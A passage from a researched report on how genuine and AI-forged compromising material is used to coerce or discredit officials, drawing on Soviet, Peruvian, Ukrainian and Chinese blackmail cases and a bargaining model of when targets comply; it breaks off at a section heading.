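# Synthetic compromising material used against officials, judges and election administrators

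## What compromising material is and how a threat with it works

Compromising material is information, true or false, that would damage a person if it came out, and that someone holds or uses for that reason. The Russian word for it, *kompromat*, shortens the phrase for "compromising material" and began as secret-police jargon. The economist Mark Harrison, in the University of Warwick's *Kompromat*, dates the practice to the years after 1918, when the new Soviet secret police began keeping files on ordinary citizens' weaknesses. A file might note that someone listened to Western radio, came from a family that had once owned property, or cursed the party's leaders when drunk. Officers consulted these notes when the person asked for a promotion, a university place or a trip abroad, but never disclosed them. The word reached print only as Soviet censorship collapsed in the second half of the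 1980s. In 1990s Russia it came to mean damaging stories, real or faked, that people planted in the press to bring down a rival.

Synthetic compromising material is compromising material that someone has fabricated or altered with software, including generative AI (programs that produce text, images, audio or video on request). Not all compromising material is synthetic, and a defender who receives a file will not know at first whether it is.

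### Four kinds of material

Genuine material records something the target really did, without anyone arranging it, and targets produce much of it themselves. *Kompromat used to be a KGB tool in the Soviet Union* (Pearce, 2017), a short account by a scholar of post-Soviet media, lists hidden cameras in flats and hotel rooms, a friend's screenshot of an awkward photograph, and private messages, which have turned up as printouts in interrogations in Azerbaijan.

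Staged material also records a real event, but one that the adversary set up, such as a meeting with a prostitute or a bribe offered by someone posing as a businessman in a room with a camera in the wall. In a cruder version, an actor plays the target. In RUSI's *Why Russian spies almost certainly have damaging 'kompromat' on Donald Trump*, an expert at the British defence think tank recalled that this had happened on several occasions. A staged film needs no editing, so a laboratory cannot rule out staging by finding no trace of editing.

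Altered material is a real photograph, recording or document that someone has changed. A version made with ordinary editing is called a cheapfake. Examples include a face pasted onto another photograph and a recording cut to mislead. An unedited image or recording with a false caption is also a cheapfake.

Wholly generated material does not record any real event. Much of it consists of deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings generated or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. It also includes forged bank statements and invented chat logs, though few people would call these deepfakes. Pornographic fakes have drawn most of the attention, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that fake content can show any activity that would damage a reputation. Genuine and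 fake material can also be mixed, as when a bundle of genuine stolen emails includes one forged page.

Live impersonation, in which a caller uses an official's cloned voice to trick a colleague into following false instructions, is outside the subject of this report because it deceives the colleague without putting pressure on the official.

### Three uses

Coercion is a private threat to publish compromising material unless the target pays or acts as told. For example, a deputy energy minister might receive a video that seems to show her with a lover, along with an instruction to approve a pipeline permit by Friday. Nobody else has seen the video. When someone sends the same threat to many targets, usually for money, it is an extortion campaign.

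Discrediting means publishing material to destroy the target's reputation, without making a demand. Two days before an election, for example, a dozen accounts might post a recording in which a member of parliament appears to sell his vote. Nobody contacted him beforehand, so he could not have prevented it by complying.

Intimidation is the use of compromising material, or the prospect of it, to make people leave office, stay silent or not run. Suppose faked nude images of three women on a town council circulate within a month. A fourth woman, who had planned to run, reads about it and decides not to, though no one ever contacted her. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that influence policy with both bribes and threats ("silver or lead") and finds the same effect at the scale of a country, where punishment makes office less rewarding and able people have less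 reason to enter public life.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar classification. It defines blackmail as threatening to release fake content unless the victim meets financial demands, while defamation covers both ruining people and forcing them out of public activity. This definition of blackmail is too narrow for officials, because an adversary may want a signature or a document from them rather than money. Harrison describes the Soviet recruitment of informers as blackmail in which no money changed hands.

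Publishing compromising material can discredit a target, but it also ends the coercer's leverage, because the target no longer has a secret to protect. Harrison calls published kompromat "spent". A coercer can therefore threaten first and publish later, but can hardly do the reverse. The Azerbaijani journalist Khadija Ismayilova, for instance, refused an anonymous demand that she leave, and her blackmailer then released the recordings online over two years, as Pearce recounts. Successful coercion leaves no public trace, so published cases are overrepresented in the record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AI-enabled extortion among the harms whose prevalence experts cannot agree on, partly because victims are reluctant to report.

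The holder of compromising material may be the target's own superior rather than an enemy. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) examines leaders who keep material on their subordinates so that they can trust what those subordinates tell them. Harrison argues that a Soviet party boss choosing between a clean deputy and a tainted one had good reason to prefer the tainted one, who could never become a rival. In a ministry or court, the pressure may therefore come from someone more senior, and a reporting procedure that runs only through the line manager will miss that case.

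### What an official could be made to do

A blackmailer might demand that a minister approve or block a contract, licence or appointment, quietly drop a sanction, or reveal what the cabinet discussed. A legislator's single vote seldom decides much, but a legislator can also stall a bill in committee, introduce an amendment written by someone else, stay away from a close vote or pass on confidential committee papers.

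Civil servants have less authority but more access, and one could be pressed to copy a file, skew the scoring of a tender, let an application go missing or give an outsider a login. A judge could be pressed to rule a certain way, grant bail, adjourn until a witness has left the country, or step aside so that the case goes to a colleague. An election administrator, meaning an official who runs voter registration, polling or the count, could delay the certification of a result, release voter data, let an outsider near the equipment, falsely announce that something went wrong, or resign shortly before polling day.

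Many of the acts a coercer might demand are delays or omissions that colleagues would take for ordinary slowness, and some, such as a judge's withdrawal from a case, may need little explanation. An institution can gauge its exposure by listing what one person can do alone and without a record. To force an act that requires two signatures, the coercer would need a hold over both signers.

### The target's choice

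The analysis of threats as bargaining comes from the study of war. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Thomas Schelling observed that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the victim can avoid the harm by complying, and only if complying is less bad for the victim than the harm. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) modelled this as a small game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the outcome or punishes.

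For compromising material four quantities matter. Let L be the target's loss if the material comes out, r the chance of publication after a refusal, c the chance of publication after the target has complied, and D the cost to the target of doing what the blackmailer asks. A target who refuses expects to lose r × L. One who complies pays D for certain and still expects to lose c × L. Complying is cheaper only if D + c × L is less than r × L, which rearranges to:

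D < (r − c) × L

Suppose the deputy minister deciding on the pipeline permit rates the harm from the video's release at 100 points on her own scale, for the loss of her post and a bad year at home. She puts the probability of release at r = 0.6 if she refuses and c = 0.1 if she complies. She rates the harm from approving the permit at 30, for the breach of duty and the risk that an auditor notices. Her expected harm is then 60 if she refuses and 30 + 10 = 40 if she complies. She complies, because 30 is less than (0.6 − 0.1) × 100 = 50. Small changes to the example would reverse her decision.

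| What she faces | Refusing costs | Complying costs | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand as above (D = 30, c = 0.1) | 60 | 40 | Comply |
| A graver demand (D = 70) | 60 | 80 | Refuse |
| The original demand, made twice | 60 | 70 | Refuse |
| The original demand, from someone whose silence is worthless (c = 0.6) | 60 | 90 | Refuse |

In the bottom row c equals r, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and even a trivial demand fails the test. A blackmailer offers a lower chance of publication in return for obedience. If obeying does not lower that chance, the blackmailer has nothing to offer, however terrible the material is.

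That gap is hard to create. A digital file has no single original to hand over, and no court will enforce a promise of silence. Even a blackmailer who means to keep the bargain may fail. Hübert and Little note that material can leak by accident, or because its holder wrongly believes that the target has cheated. So c is never quite zero. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki 2025) centres its model of repeated blackmail on the blackmailer's inability to commit to making no further demands.

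Leppämäki finds conditions under which blackmail works, and Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, explain how. In their model, the threatener cannot commit to publishing if the victim refuses, or to keeping quiet if the victim pays. If publishing would harm him, the threat is empty and he gets no money. If he would gain from publishing, the result depends on whether the game has a fixed end. With a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener publishes. With no fixed end, the victim may go on paying indefinitely, and the threatener keeps quiet because he expects the next payment. So c can be low without any promise, but the victim then faces a long series of demands. An official who weighs a single favour against the loss of a career is probably using the wrong D, because it leaves out the later demands.

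Complying also raises L, the loss from exposure. Before she signs, the deputy minister has an embarrassing video to fear, and it may be false. Afterwards the blackmailer also knows about a real offence, the corrupt permit she signed. Suppose exposure would then cost her 200 instead of 100, and c is 0.2. The simple formula keeps L at 100, so complying costs 30 + 20 = 50, which is less than the 60 for refusing. With L at 200, complying costs 30 + 40 = 70, which is more. The simple formula therefore understates the cost of complying, most of all for someone who has done nothing wrong.

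r depends largely on what the blackmailer would lose by publishing. In Good Authority, a site where scholars write for the public, the political scientist Scott Radnitz considered a hypothetical case in which the Kremlin held ruinous evidence against President Trump. Publishing it might have replaced him with a harsher opponent, so the threat would have been weak. Embarrassing but survivable material would have made a more credible threat. A large L can therefore go with a small r, which a frightened target is unlikely to notice.

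Few people do this arithmetic when the message arrives. They guess at r and c, usually alone and in a hurry, and shame can make them estimate L well above the harm publication would do to them. The inequality is more useful to the colleague or security officer they turn to, who can use it to see which guesses need checking.

### What a forgery might change

Of the four terms, a forgery bears most directly on L and c.

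L may fall because others may not believe the material. An official who can show that she was in another city on the night in question may lose little. How far this helps depends on the audience. Where the government controls the press, Pearce writes, people treat even implausible rumours as possibly true. By contrast, according to Alena Ledeneva, whom Hübert and Little cite, Russian voters in the 1990s saw so much kompromat that only the most scandalous revelations still affected them. Doubt also lowers L for genuine material, and the advantage a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake is called the liar's dividend. Exposing a forgery does not always remove the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives child sexual abuse material as an example of content that does damage even when everyone knows it is synthetic, and an official whose face is on a faked intimate image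 may likewise find it humiliating.

c may rise because anyone can make another. The target of a genuine recording can at least hope that only one person has it. With a forgery, the sender can delete every copy and produce a new one the next morning, and so can a stranger who has the target's photographs. Shavell and Spier assumed that a threat, once carried out, cannot be repeated. A forger is under no such limit, which makes the offer of silence worth less, and also means that a target who refuses and sits through one publication may face another.

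## Judging the threat: how well blackmail of officials worked before cheap forgery

Before software could make convincing fakes, blackmailers relied mostly on things their targets had really done. Some got years of secrets or a compliant court, and others got nothing. In three closely comparable Cold War cases, all within about seven years, the KGB, the Soviet security service, took sexual photographs of Western men and got a different result from each.

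### Three men the KGB photographed

John Vassall was a junior clerk on the staff of the British naval attaché in Moscow. In 1954 the KGB got him drunk at a party and photographed him with several men. Sex between men was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. The KGB demanded that he spy, and he did so for eight years, first at the embassy and from 1956 at the Admiralty in London, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy. He handed over several thousand classified documents, including some on radar, torpedoes and anti-submarine equipment. His employers came to suspect him only after a KGB officer defected in 1961. Police arrested him in September 1962, and he served ten years of an 18-year sentence.

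How much of Vassall's spying the blackmail explains is still disputed. The KGB also paid him, and he was spending about £3,000 a year on a salary of £750. MI5, the British security service, told civil servants in 1964 that he claimed to have started under blackmail but had later become "a mercenary spy". The writer Rebecca West suggested in the same year that the KGB had probably arranged the party to give him an excuse if he was caught. Alex Grant, who published a book on the affair in 2024, believes that the KGB groomed him and that the moral climate of the time trapped him. The KGB may well have used the photographs to get the first documents. After that it also had proof that he was a spy, which was more damaging than the party. The money made it easier for him to carry on, though no one can now say how long he would have continued without it.

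Joseph Alsop was a journalist, not an official, but the KGB approached him in much the same way. His fiercely anti-Communist column ran in more than 250 American newspapers. On a visit to Moscow in early 1957, he slept with a man working for the secret police. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Tried to Blackmail U.S. Journalist, Book Says* (1994), Soviet agents then confronted him with photographs and urged him to work for them undercover.

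Alsop's account survives in a memorandum that CIA director Allen Dulles (1957) sent to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. The Soviet officers held several long conversations with Alsop in Moscow and Leningrad, mostly about politics and his writings. They alluded to the Lubyanka, the secret police headquarters and prison, and to homosexuality being a crime. They asked for nothing classified, but he feared this was only the beginning. He signed nothing, though they tried to get him to. To protect himself against further pressure, he wrote a long account of what had happened. A fuller release of the memorandum adds that someone advised him to leave the country. When the American embassy ordered his tickets, the Soviet authorities delayed him for a day before letting him go.

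Two friends persuaded Alsop to write a full account for the FBI, according to The New Republic's *Ben Bradlee*. They were Chip Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, and Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations. Few clerks have friends in such senior posts. Bohlen and Wisner hoped that a full confession would leave the KGB with nothing to threaten Alsop with.

Reporting the blackmail attempt still hurt Alsop. Hoover circulated the material among senior members of the Eisenhower administration, whom Alsop had often attacked in print. Years later, the KGB mailed the photographs to several Washington journalists. The New Republic dates the mailing to 1970, and the Los Angeles Times to about 1972. Alsop kept criticizing the Soviet Union but never returned. His friends and American intelligence officials kept the secret until after his death in 1989, when a biographer began work on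 it.

Anthony Courtney was a retired naval officer and a Conservative member of the British parliament. In August 1965 a handbill with photographs of him and a woman reached the press, his wife, and his political friends and enemies. It was headed "I'm not a Profumo, but ...", a reference to John Profumo, the war minister who had resigned over an affair two years earlier. The CIA's review of *Sailor in a Russian Frame*, Courtney's memoir, describes the handbill as a KGB operation and notes that within a year he had lost his wife, his seat and most of his business.

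The affair had taken place about four years earlier, when Courtney was a widower, but the handbill implied adultery. It used genuine photographs to mislead, which makes it a cheapfake. It is less clear whether anyone threatened him. According to Retroculturati's blog post *Sailor in a Russian Frame* (2017), the KGB urged him to quit, and he did nothing except visit the head of MI5, Roger Hollis, who thought the photographs were fake. The post gets the year of Courtney's election defeat wrong, so its account of the demand may be wrong too. If there was no demand, this was discrediting rather than blackmail from the start, and he never had the chance to refuse.

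It is also uncertain whether the handbill cost him his seat. He survived an attempt by his local party to drop him, then lost at the 1966 general election. Labour, the opposing party, won nationally that year, so he might have lost even without the photographs.

### Coercion among American spies

Three cases are too few to show how common each outcome was. The nearest thing to a count comes from a US Defense Department research centre. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) covers 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Most had been convicted. The rest had defected, died or struck a deal, but left clear evidence of espionage. Researchers used newspapers, biographies and other open sources, and gave each person one main motive and any number of lesser ones.

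| Began spying | People | Coercion the sole or main motive | Coercion a motive of any strength | Money the sole or main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 | 47 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Coercion was the main motive for 5 of the 209, or about 2 per cent, and played some part for 11, or about 5 per cent. Money was the main motive for 102. In a separate tally by Taylor and Snow, in *Cold War Spies*, money was also the most common motive, at 55.4 per cent of cases.

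Herbig attributes the decline of coercion to changes that weakened its two usual threats. The fall of the Berlin Wall removed the threat that Communist governments would harm relatives in Eastern Europe, and growing acceptance of homosexuality weakened the threat of exposing someone as homosexual. The dates only partly fit this explanation, because the Wall stood until November 1989 and none of the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s did so mainly under coercion.

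The database contains people who spied and leaves out everyone who received a threat and refused, so the 2 per cent is not the success rate of blackmail. Five people in the table could mean that foreign services threatened ten Americans over those decades and succeeded half the time, or that they threatened five hundred and succeeded once in a hundred attempts.

The database also covers only espionage, so it would not include a legislator who missed a vote or a judge who adjourned a trial under pressure. Spies who were never identified are missing as well. It cannot be used to determine how people behave when their own government holds compromising material on them, because everyone in it was an American and most were working for a foreign power.

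The motives are uncertain too. Herbig warns that the only evidence of some people's motives is what they said afterwards to justify themselves, and a spy on trial has good reason to say that someone forced him. Arne Treholt, a Norwegian diplomat convicted in the 1980s of spying for the Soviet Union, first told the court that he had wanted to lower tensions between the nuclear powers. When that failed, he claimed that the Soviets had blackmailed him with photographs, according to *Kim Philby* on Coldspur, an independent researcher's blog. The Norwegian authorities had already found piles of cash in his flat. Claims like this inflate the count of coerced spies, but the count may also miss some who were never caught, and no one knows which error is larger.

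The figures give security officers some reason to worry more about money than blackmail, since far more of the Americans known to have betrayed secrets wanted money than were being blackmailed. Of those who began after 1990, 60 per cent had volunteered, so no one had needed to put pressure on them.

### Rule by files

A foreign service that blackmails a clerk has to work in secret and can do little if he reports it to his own security office, but a government that blackmails its own officials also controls that office.

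In 1999 someone secretly recorded President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine discussing a coming election with his security chief and his interior minister. Kuchma wanted the directors of the country's collective farms to deliver votes. He ordered that a tax official visit each director and explain that the material on file could easily put him in jail the next day. The economist James Choy reprints these orders in his paper *Kompromat* (2020), taking them from the work of Keith Darden, a political scientist who studied the Ukrainian system.

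In the system Darden describes, leaders condoned and even encouraged corruption among the elite. The tax ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police recorded the offences and built criminal cases, which they held until the president needed something. As long as a person obeyed, the state only watched and sometimes took a share of the proceeds.

This kind of arrangement makes a promise of silence easier to believe, because a president who expects to need the same farm director at the next election has a reason to keep him out of prison. The president can also carry out the threat easily, by letting an ordinary prosecution go ahead. Refusing is therefore much riskier than obeying. The recording proves that Kuchma gave the order, but it does not show how many directors obeyed.

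Choy finds similar files elsewhere. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, prime minister of Pakistan in the 1970s, had a "dossier cell" that wrote up the offences of prominent people. A later government examined the reports and found that many described crimes, with no sign that anyone had acted on them. In Russia in the 1990s, a general in charge of a regional anti-crime unit said he had the names and addresses he needed to attack the gangs, but complained that they had protection from above. His men could only collect kompromat "and wait for a good moment".

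When a government uses its files, it can also vouch for them. Yury Skuratov, Russia's prosecutor general, was investigating corruption in President Boris Yeltsin's administration in 1999 when state television showed a man who looked like him in bed with two prostitutes. On 7 April Vladimir Putin, then head of the FSB, the KGB's main successor, said on television that the man was Skuratov. He called for Skuratov to resign and for a fuller criminal investigation, according to The Atlantic's *How Blackmail Works in Russia* (2017). There was a rumour that the man who delivered the tape to the channel looked like Putin.

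The episode ended with Skuratov discredited, whatever had happened before. The Cipher Brief's *Blackmail Culture Goes Digital in Putin's Russia* treats it as his downfall and a step in Putin's rise to the presidency. In UCLA's *Who, us?* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Treisman says that Russia's security services now generate most of the embarrassing material that appears in the country.

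The FSB sometimes fabricated compromising material well before generative AI, though this required a state service with its own footage of the target. In 2009, according to The Cipher Brief, the FSB took genuine film of an American diplomat walking along a Moscow street and making a telephone call, and added material to make him seem to be looking for a prostitute. The aim was to discourage the embassy from reporting on human rights.

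### Montesinos and the price of a judge

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori, left unusually full records. He made many of the people he bribed sign receipts or contracts, and he filmed the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

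| Whom he paid | Usual payment per month | Approximate total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million |

Bribing a senior judge cost two or three times the official salary, and bribing the whole judiciary cost less than a tenth of what television did. McMillan and Zoido attribute this partly to bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. Because he had more members than he needed, none of them could hold out for much. He needed three of the five Supreme Court judges. In the lower courts he had some power to choose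 who heard a case, and by 1997 the government had put 73 per cent of the judiciary on provisional terms, so it could dismiss them. But a single large television channel that refused his money could do serious damage alone.

He bought election officials in the same way. He offered Alipio Montes de Oca, a Supreme Court justice, leadership of the National Elections Board, $10,000 a month, health care and protection. Another member of the board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter. The board let Fujimori stand for a third term despite the constitutional limit.

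Most of this was bribery, but some of it was blackmail from the beginning. Intelligence agents hid cameras in a brothel, and Montesinos used the films to pressure the people in them. After his fall, judges gave dozens of these tapes to the Catholic Church to return to the people filmed. The films of the bribes also gave him a hold over the people he bribed. A judge who took an envelope on camera had created a real secret, and Montesinos told some of his visitors that they were on film. McMillan and Zoido note that the tapes also protected him from Fujimori, because releasing them could have destroyed Fujimori.

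Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the second-largest television channel, lost control of it after defying Montesinos. He later told an American reporter that he had turned down $19 million for control of his news programmes. In 1997 his channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a channel, so a friendly judge handed it to the minority shareholders. This led to street protests in Lima, condemnation from the US House of Representatives and a case before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and Montesinos did not silence another channel by force.

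The system collapsed because of one of its own recordings. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played reporters a tape in which Montesinos paid another congressman $15,000 to change sides. It is still unknown how Olivera got it. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that if he fell, they would fall too. Channel N, a small cable station that he had never bought, showed the tape repeatedly, and the other channels then defied him and broadcast it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

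McMillan and Zoido guess that the owners thought too many people had already seen or heard about the tape for them to ignore it. If so, obeying Montesinos no longer protected them, because he could keep his own tapes locked away but could not stop the investigations that would follow. His threat had worked for years on people who expected him to stay in power, and it failed within days once they doubted that he would. The same analysis suggests that offering insiders immunity and a cash reward for coming forward could break such a network earlier, because each member would have to worry about what the others will do.

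### Why a ruler may want people he can expose

Kuchma and Montesinos commanded police, tax inspectors and spies, so it is not obvious why either needed evidence. Choy argues that force works badly when the public thinks it unjust. Most Irish people opposed the rebels who seized central Dublin in the Easter Rising of 1916, but opinion turned against Britain when its government executed the leaders. People are much more willing to support punishing someone they believe has committed a crime, so a ruler with proof of an offence can threaten heavier punishment than one without it.

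In Choy's model, the state can use force alone to take up to a share τ of a person's lawful income. If it can also publish proof of a crime, it can inflict an extra punishment π, which depends on how strongly citizens want criminals punished and how widely the state can broadcast the evidence. The state can demand any amount b up to π from an offender for keeping quiet, in the form of money, political support or a favour.

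Suppose everyone offends. Let y be a person's lawful income, m the amount by which widespread crime reduces it, p the chance that the police detect an offence, and C the cost of the police per person. The state then collects, per person:

τ × (y − m) + p × b − C

Both π and k, the gain from the crime, limit b. If the expected payment p × b exceeds k, people stop offending and the state loses the income.

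Take a country where y is 100, τ is 20 per cent, m is 15 and k is 10. The police detect half of all offences at a cost of 2 per person, and π is 18. The state can charge each detected offender 18, because the expected payment is then 9, less than the 10 gained from the offence. It collects 17 in tax and 9 in blackmail, spends 2 on police and keeps 24. If it eliminated crime, it would collect at most 20 in tax before paying the police, so it does better by allowing crime. The country as a whole is poorer, because each offence destroys 15 to gain the offender 10.

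This explains Darden's otherwise odd combination of large police forces and tolerated corruption. The police in such a state collect evidence, and nobody expects them to deter crime. Choy predicts this system where governments are bad at collecting taxes, and where they find crime either very easy or very hard to detect. He thinks the Soviet Union left its successor states with weak tax collection and strong security services. In the model, the rich get away with more than the poor because the poor cannot pay enough to be worth blackmailing.

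The model depends on the state limiting its demands. Choy assumes it does this to protect its reputation, since offenders who heard of endless demands would stop offending. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has no such reason to hold back. The evidence for the theory is also mostly examples, many from Russia.

Hübert and Little see compromising files as a way to get honest reports from subordinates, and they identify a cost that Choy leaves out. Once people know that an organisation keeps such files, its members' reputations suffer even if nothing leaks, and someone who would have told the truth anyway may stop reporting altogether.

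Nalepa and Sonin (2020), in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, study political rivals rather than subordinates. They ask why so few new democracies open the files of the old secret police. A government with something to hide has an obvious motive for delay, so they consider the harder case of a leader who has nothing to hide and faces a challenger who may have been an informer. A former security officer knows the truth about the challenger and can demand policy concessions, publishing what he knows if the challenger does not concede enough.

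Voters know that the challenger might be compromised but cannot tell, and they don't want a president who takes orders from an old spy. Opening the files would settle the question. A compromised challenger would have to leave the race, so the incumbent would face an opponent everyone knew to be clean. She may do better to keep the files closed and run against someone under suspicion. She has more reason to do this when her own policies are further from what the median voter wants, because she then needs the help more, and when the challenger is more likely to be compromised.

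Nalepa and Sonin test this on post-communist Europe between 1990 and 2018 and find less disclosure where the model predicts less. Their sample is only 14 electoral terms, so the test gives the idea only limited support. For anyone protecting a parliament, the model implies a risk that a government with no secrets of its own may still choose to leave old files within a blackmailer's reach.

Research on Russian legislators fits less well with the idea that rulers keep people they can expose. *Corruption and Cooptation in Autocracy* found that deputies whose corruption left them open to exposure were roughly 20 per cent more likely to leave office after a single term. It found little evidence that they feared punishment from voters or the police. A party may use such people and then replace them, which would fit the theories. But if the deputies do not fear exposure, the threat of it is weaker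 than Choy assumes.

### When coercion worked

In every case that produced compliance, the target had done something he needed to hide, some authority was able and willing to punish him for it, and he had no one he could safely tell.

| Target | What the blackmailer had | Who could punish it | Whom the target could tell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassall, 1954 | Photographs of illegal acts | British and Soviet courts | An employer bound by the same law | Eight years of documents |
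| Alsop, 1957 | Photographs of illegal acts | Soviet courts, and opinion at home | An ambassador and a senior CIA officer | Nothing |
| Courtney, 1965 | Photographs of a lawful affair | Voters, his party and his wife | MI5, by one account | No compliance, but a lost seat |
| Ukrainian farm directors, 1999 | Evidence of offences | The government making the demand | No independent authority | An order on tape, with the effect unknown |
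| Peruvian judges and politicians, 1998–2000 | Films of bribes | Peruvian courts, if the tapes came out | Courts and television that Montesinos had largely bought | Rulings and votes, until a tape leaked |

The KGB could not send Vassall to a British prison, but its photographs were dangerous because British law and British employers could punish him for what was in them. Governments that criminalised private conduct gave hostile services a hold over government staff. When an official had taken a bribe, the law was sound and the hold came from the official's own misconduct, which is harder to remove by reform.

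Comparing Vassall with Alsop makes a good case for having someone safe to tell, but the men also differed in other ways that might account for part of the result. Alsop was famous, well connected and due to fly home. Vassall was a lonely clerk who stayed in Moscow for two more years, within easy reach of the people who had photographed him. Character matters too. Khadija Ismayilova, the Azerbaijani journalist, knew that her blackmailer had private recordings and refused in 2012 anyway. Still, a trusted person to report to is the only difference between Alsop and Vassall that an employer can supply.

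Reporting the blackmail attempt stopped the KGB from getting anything out of Alsop, but it did not keep the photographs private. Hoover's use of the file is a reason to decide in advance who may read such a report, because an official who expects it to reach his political enemies will keep quiet.

The successes on record came to light through the blackmailers' own side. British investigators found Vassall through a KGB defector, Kuchma's order is known because someone recorded him, and a tape from Montesinos's own collection exposed him. Bhutto's files became known when a later government looked into them. No target came forward first in any of these cases. Successes that no defector or stolen tape revealed are probably missing from the record.

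Refusals can stay hidden as well. Alsop's stayed secret from the public for 37 years, and an official who quietly told a superior and heard nothing more would leave even less of a record. A ministry that has never received a report of blackmail cannot tell from that alone whether nobody has tried it, its staff refused without saying so, or someone is complying now.

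## Judging the threat: what changes when a forgery costs almost nothing

Most of the blackmailers described so far had to catch their targets doing something compromising, and only a few could fabricate the evidence. Pearce notes that in the Soviet era, convincing fakes required professionals and cost too much to use against any but the highest-priority targets. The closest precedent for cheap forgery comes from China, where from about 2009 small gangs sent edited photographs to hundreds of officials and asked for money.

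### The Shuangfeng letters

Many of the gangs came from Shuangfeng, a rural county in Hunan province that one resident described in Time's *Sex, Lies and Photoshop* as "famous for making false documents". The blackmailers made cheapfakes by putting an official's face on a pornographic picture, which they sent to him and threatened to publish. In the earliest case, in 2009, a photo studio made the picture, while later gangs used ordinary photo-editing software.

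The Paper, a Chinese news site, analysed 70 court cases from 2009 to 2016. The cases involved 331 victims, mostly senior officials in government or state-owned companies, and 129 defendants, of whom 62 came from Shuangfeng. The blackmailers demanded a total of 700 million yuan, or about $105 million, according to Sixth Tone's *Criminals Doctoring Sex Shots to Blackmail Officials*, an English summary of the analysis. They received 13.2 million yuan, less than 2 per cent of that, from 78 of the victims.

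Even as a total of demands, 700 million yuan looks too high. It averages 2.1 million a victim, yet individual demands ranged from 20,000 to 3 million, and the sums in the cases Sixth Tone describes are far below 2 million. Reports of arrests in 2013 have a similar problem. Time reported that eight suspects tried to raise $7.35 million, while Shanghai Daily's *8 accused of using fake porn to extort 4.5m yuan* puts the sum eight suspects sought at about $724,000. The roughly tenfold difference may be due to a misplaced decimal point. The sums paid are a better guide than the sums demanded.

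Shanghai Daily, citing prosecutors, reported that this gang of eight had posted more than 210 letters over two years and received 255,000 yuan. That is about 1,200 yuan, or a little under $200, per letter, and about 16,000 yuan a year for each member if they split it equally. Police seized another 150 letters that the gang had not yet sent.

Wang Xiang, a Shuangfeng man, sent computer-made pornographic images to 27 senior officials around the country in 2012. One of them paid him a total of 23,000 yuan, and Wang went to prison for five years. A forger identified only as Mr Zhang collected 2.1 million yuan from about 50 officials, an average of 42,000 each, according to Digital Trends' *Photoshopped porn pics generate big bucks for blackmailer (and a jail term)*. The 50 doesn't include anyone who ignored him. If the gang's payers gave as much on average as Zhang's did, about six of its 210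 letters brought in money, or 3 per cent, which is close to Wang Xiang's one in 27.

In The Paper's court cases, by contrast, 78 of 331 victims (24 per cent) paid. Much of the difference probably comes from which victims appear in court files. Police can trace a bank transfer, but they may never hear of an official who threw the letter away. Not everyone who sent money was giving in, either. The president of a district court in Changsha, Hunan's capital, told The Paper that he wired the 520,000 yuan demanded so that the transfer could serve as evidence.

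### Why innocent officials paid

An official who had never met the woman in the picture knew that it was fake, but he feared the investigation that might follow. Chen reported in *Photoshop experts wanted*, for the South China Morning Post, that many officials paid because they thought circulating the photographs would prompt an investigation. Li Yingzhi, a Beijing lawyer, told Sixth Tone that even innocent officials would rather send money than see their reputations ruined. One victim who wired 680,000 yuan said he had lost money to avoid misfortune.

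The timing made this worse. At the end of 2012 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's new leader, began a campaign against official extravagance, and by the end of April 2013 the party's discipline inspectors had punished more than 2,000 people. A deputy department head in Shaanxi province told the Deccan Herald that once someone is accused, "no one really cares if it's true or false". Time found that many people were ready to believe the pictures. Users of Weibo, the Chinese social network, suggested that some were genuine and that the police crackdown on forgers was meant to protect guilty officials. A Renmin University survey had just reported that 95 per cent of the corrupt officials caught in 2012 kept mistresses, so a sexual photograph fitted what people already thought.

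For these men, the loss L in D < (r − c) × L came mostly from being investigated. Proving the photograph false might not have reduced it much, because an inspector who came about the alleged affair could still ask about other things, such as an expensive watch. The Deccan Herald interviewed an official in Xi'an who had received a genuine photograph of himself wearing a luxury watch, with a demand for hush money. He ignored the demand and hid the watch. Some of the officials who paid over a false picture may also have had something else to hide, but the court figures don't show how many.

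The targets also had few people they could safely tell, because going to the police meant giving the picture to the same state whose inspectors they feared. The Ministry of Public Security changed this somewhat in 2013 when it criticised Shuangfeng for letting the trade flourish. The county then began what its banners called a people's war on the blackmailers, announced 37 arrests and invited visitors to its police website to report them. The central government paid university teams to develop quick ways to check whether an image had been altered. By the time The Paper published its analysis, Shuangfeng's police said they had received only one report that year, and a lawyer in Fujian told Sixth Tone that cases were falling every year. Policing probably helped, though officials may also have learned to throw the letters away.

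### What a real recording was worth

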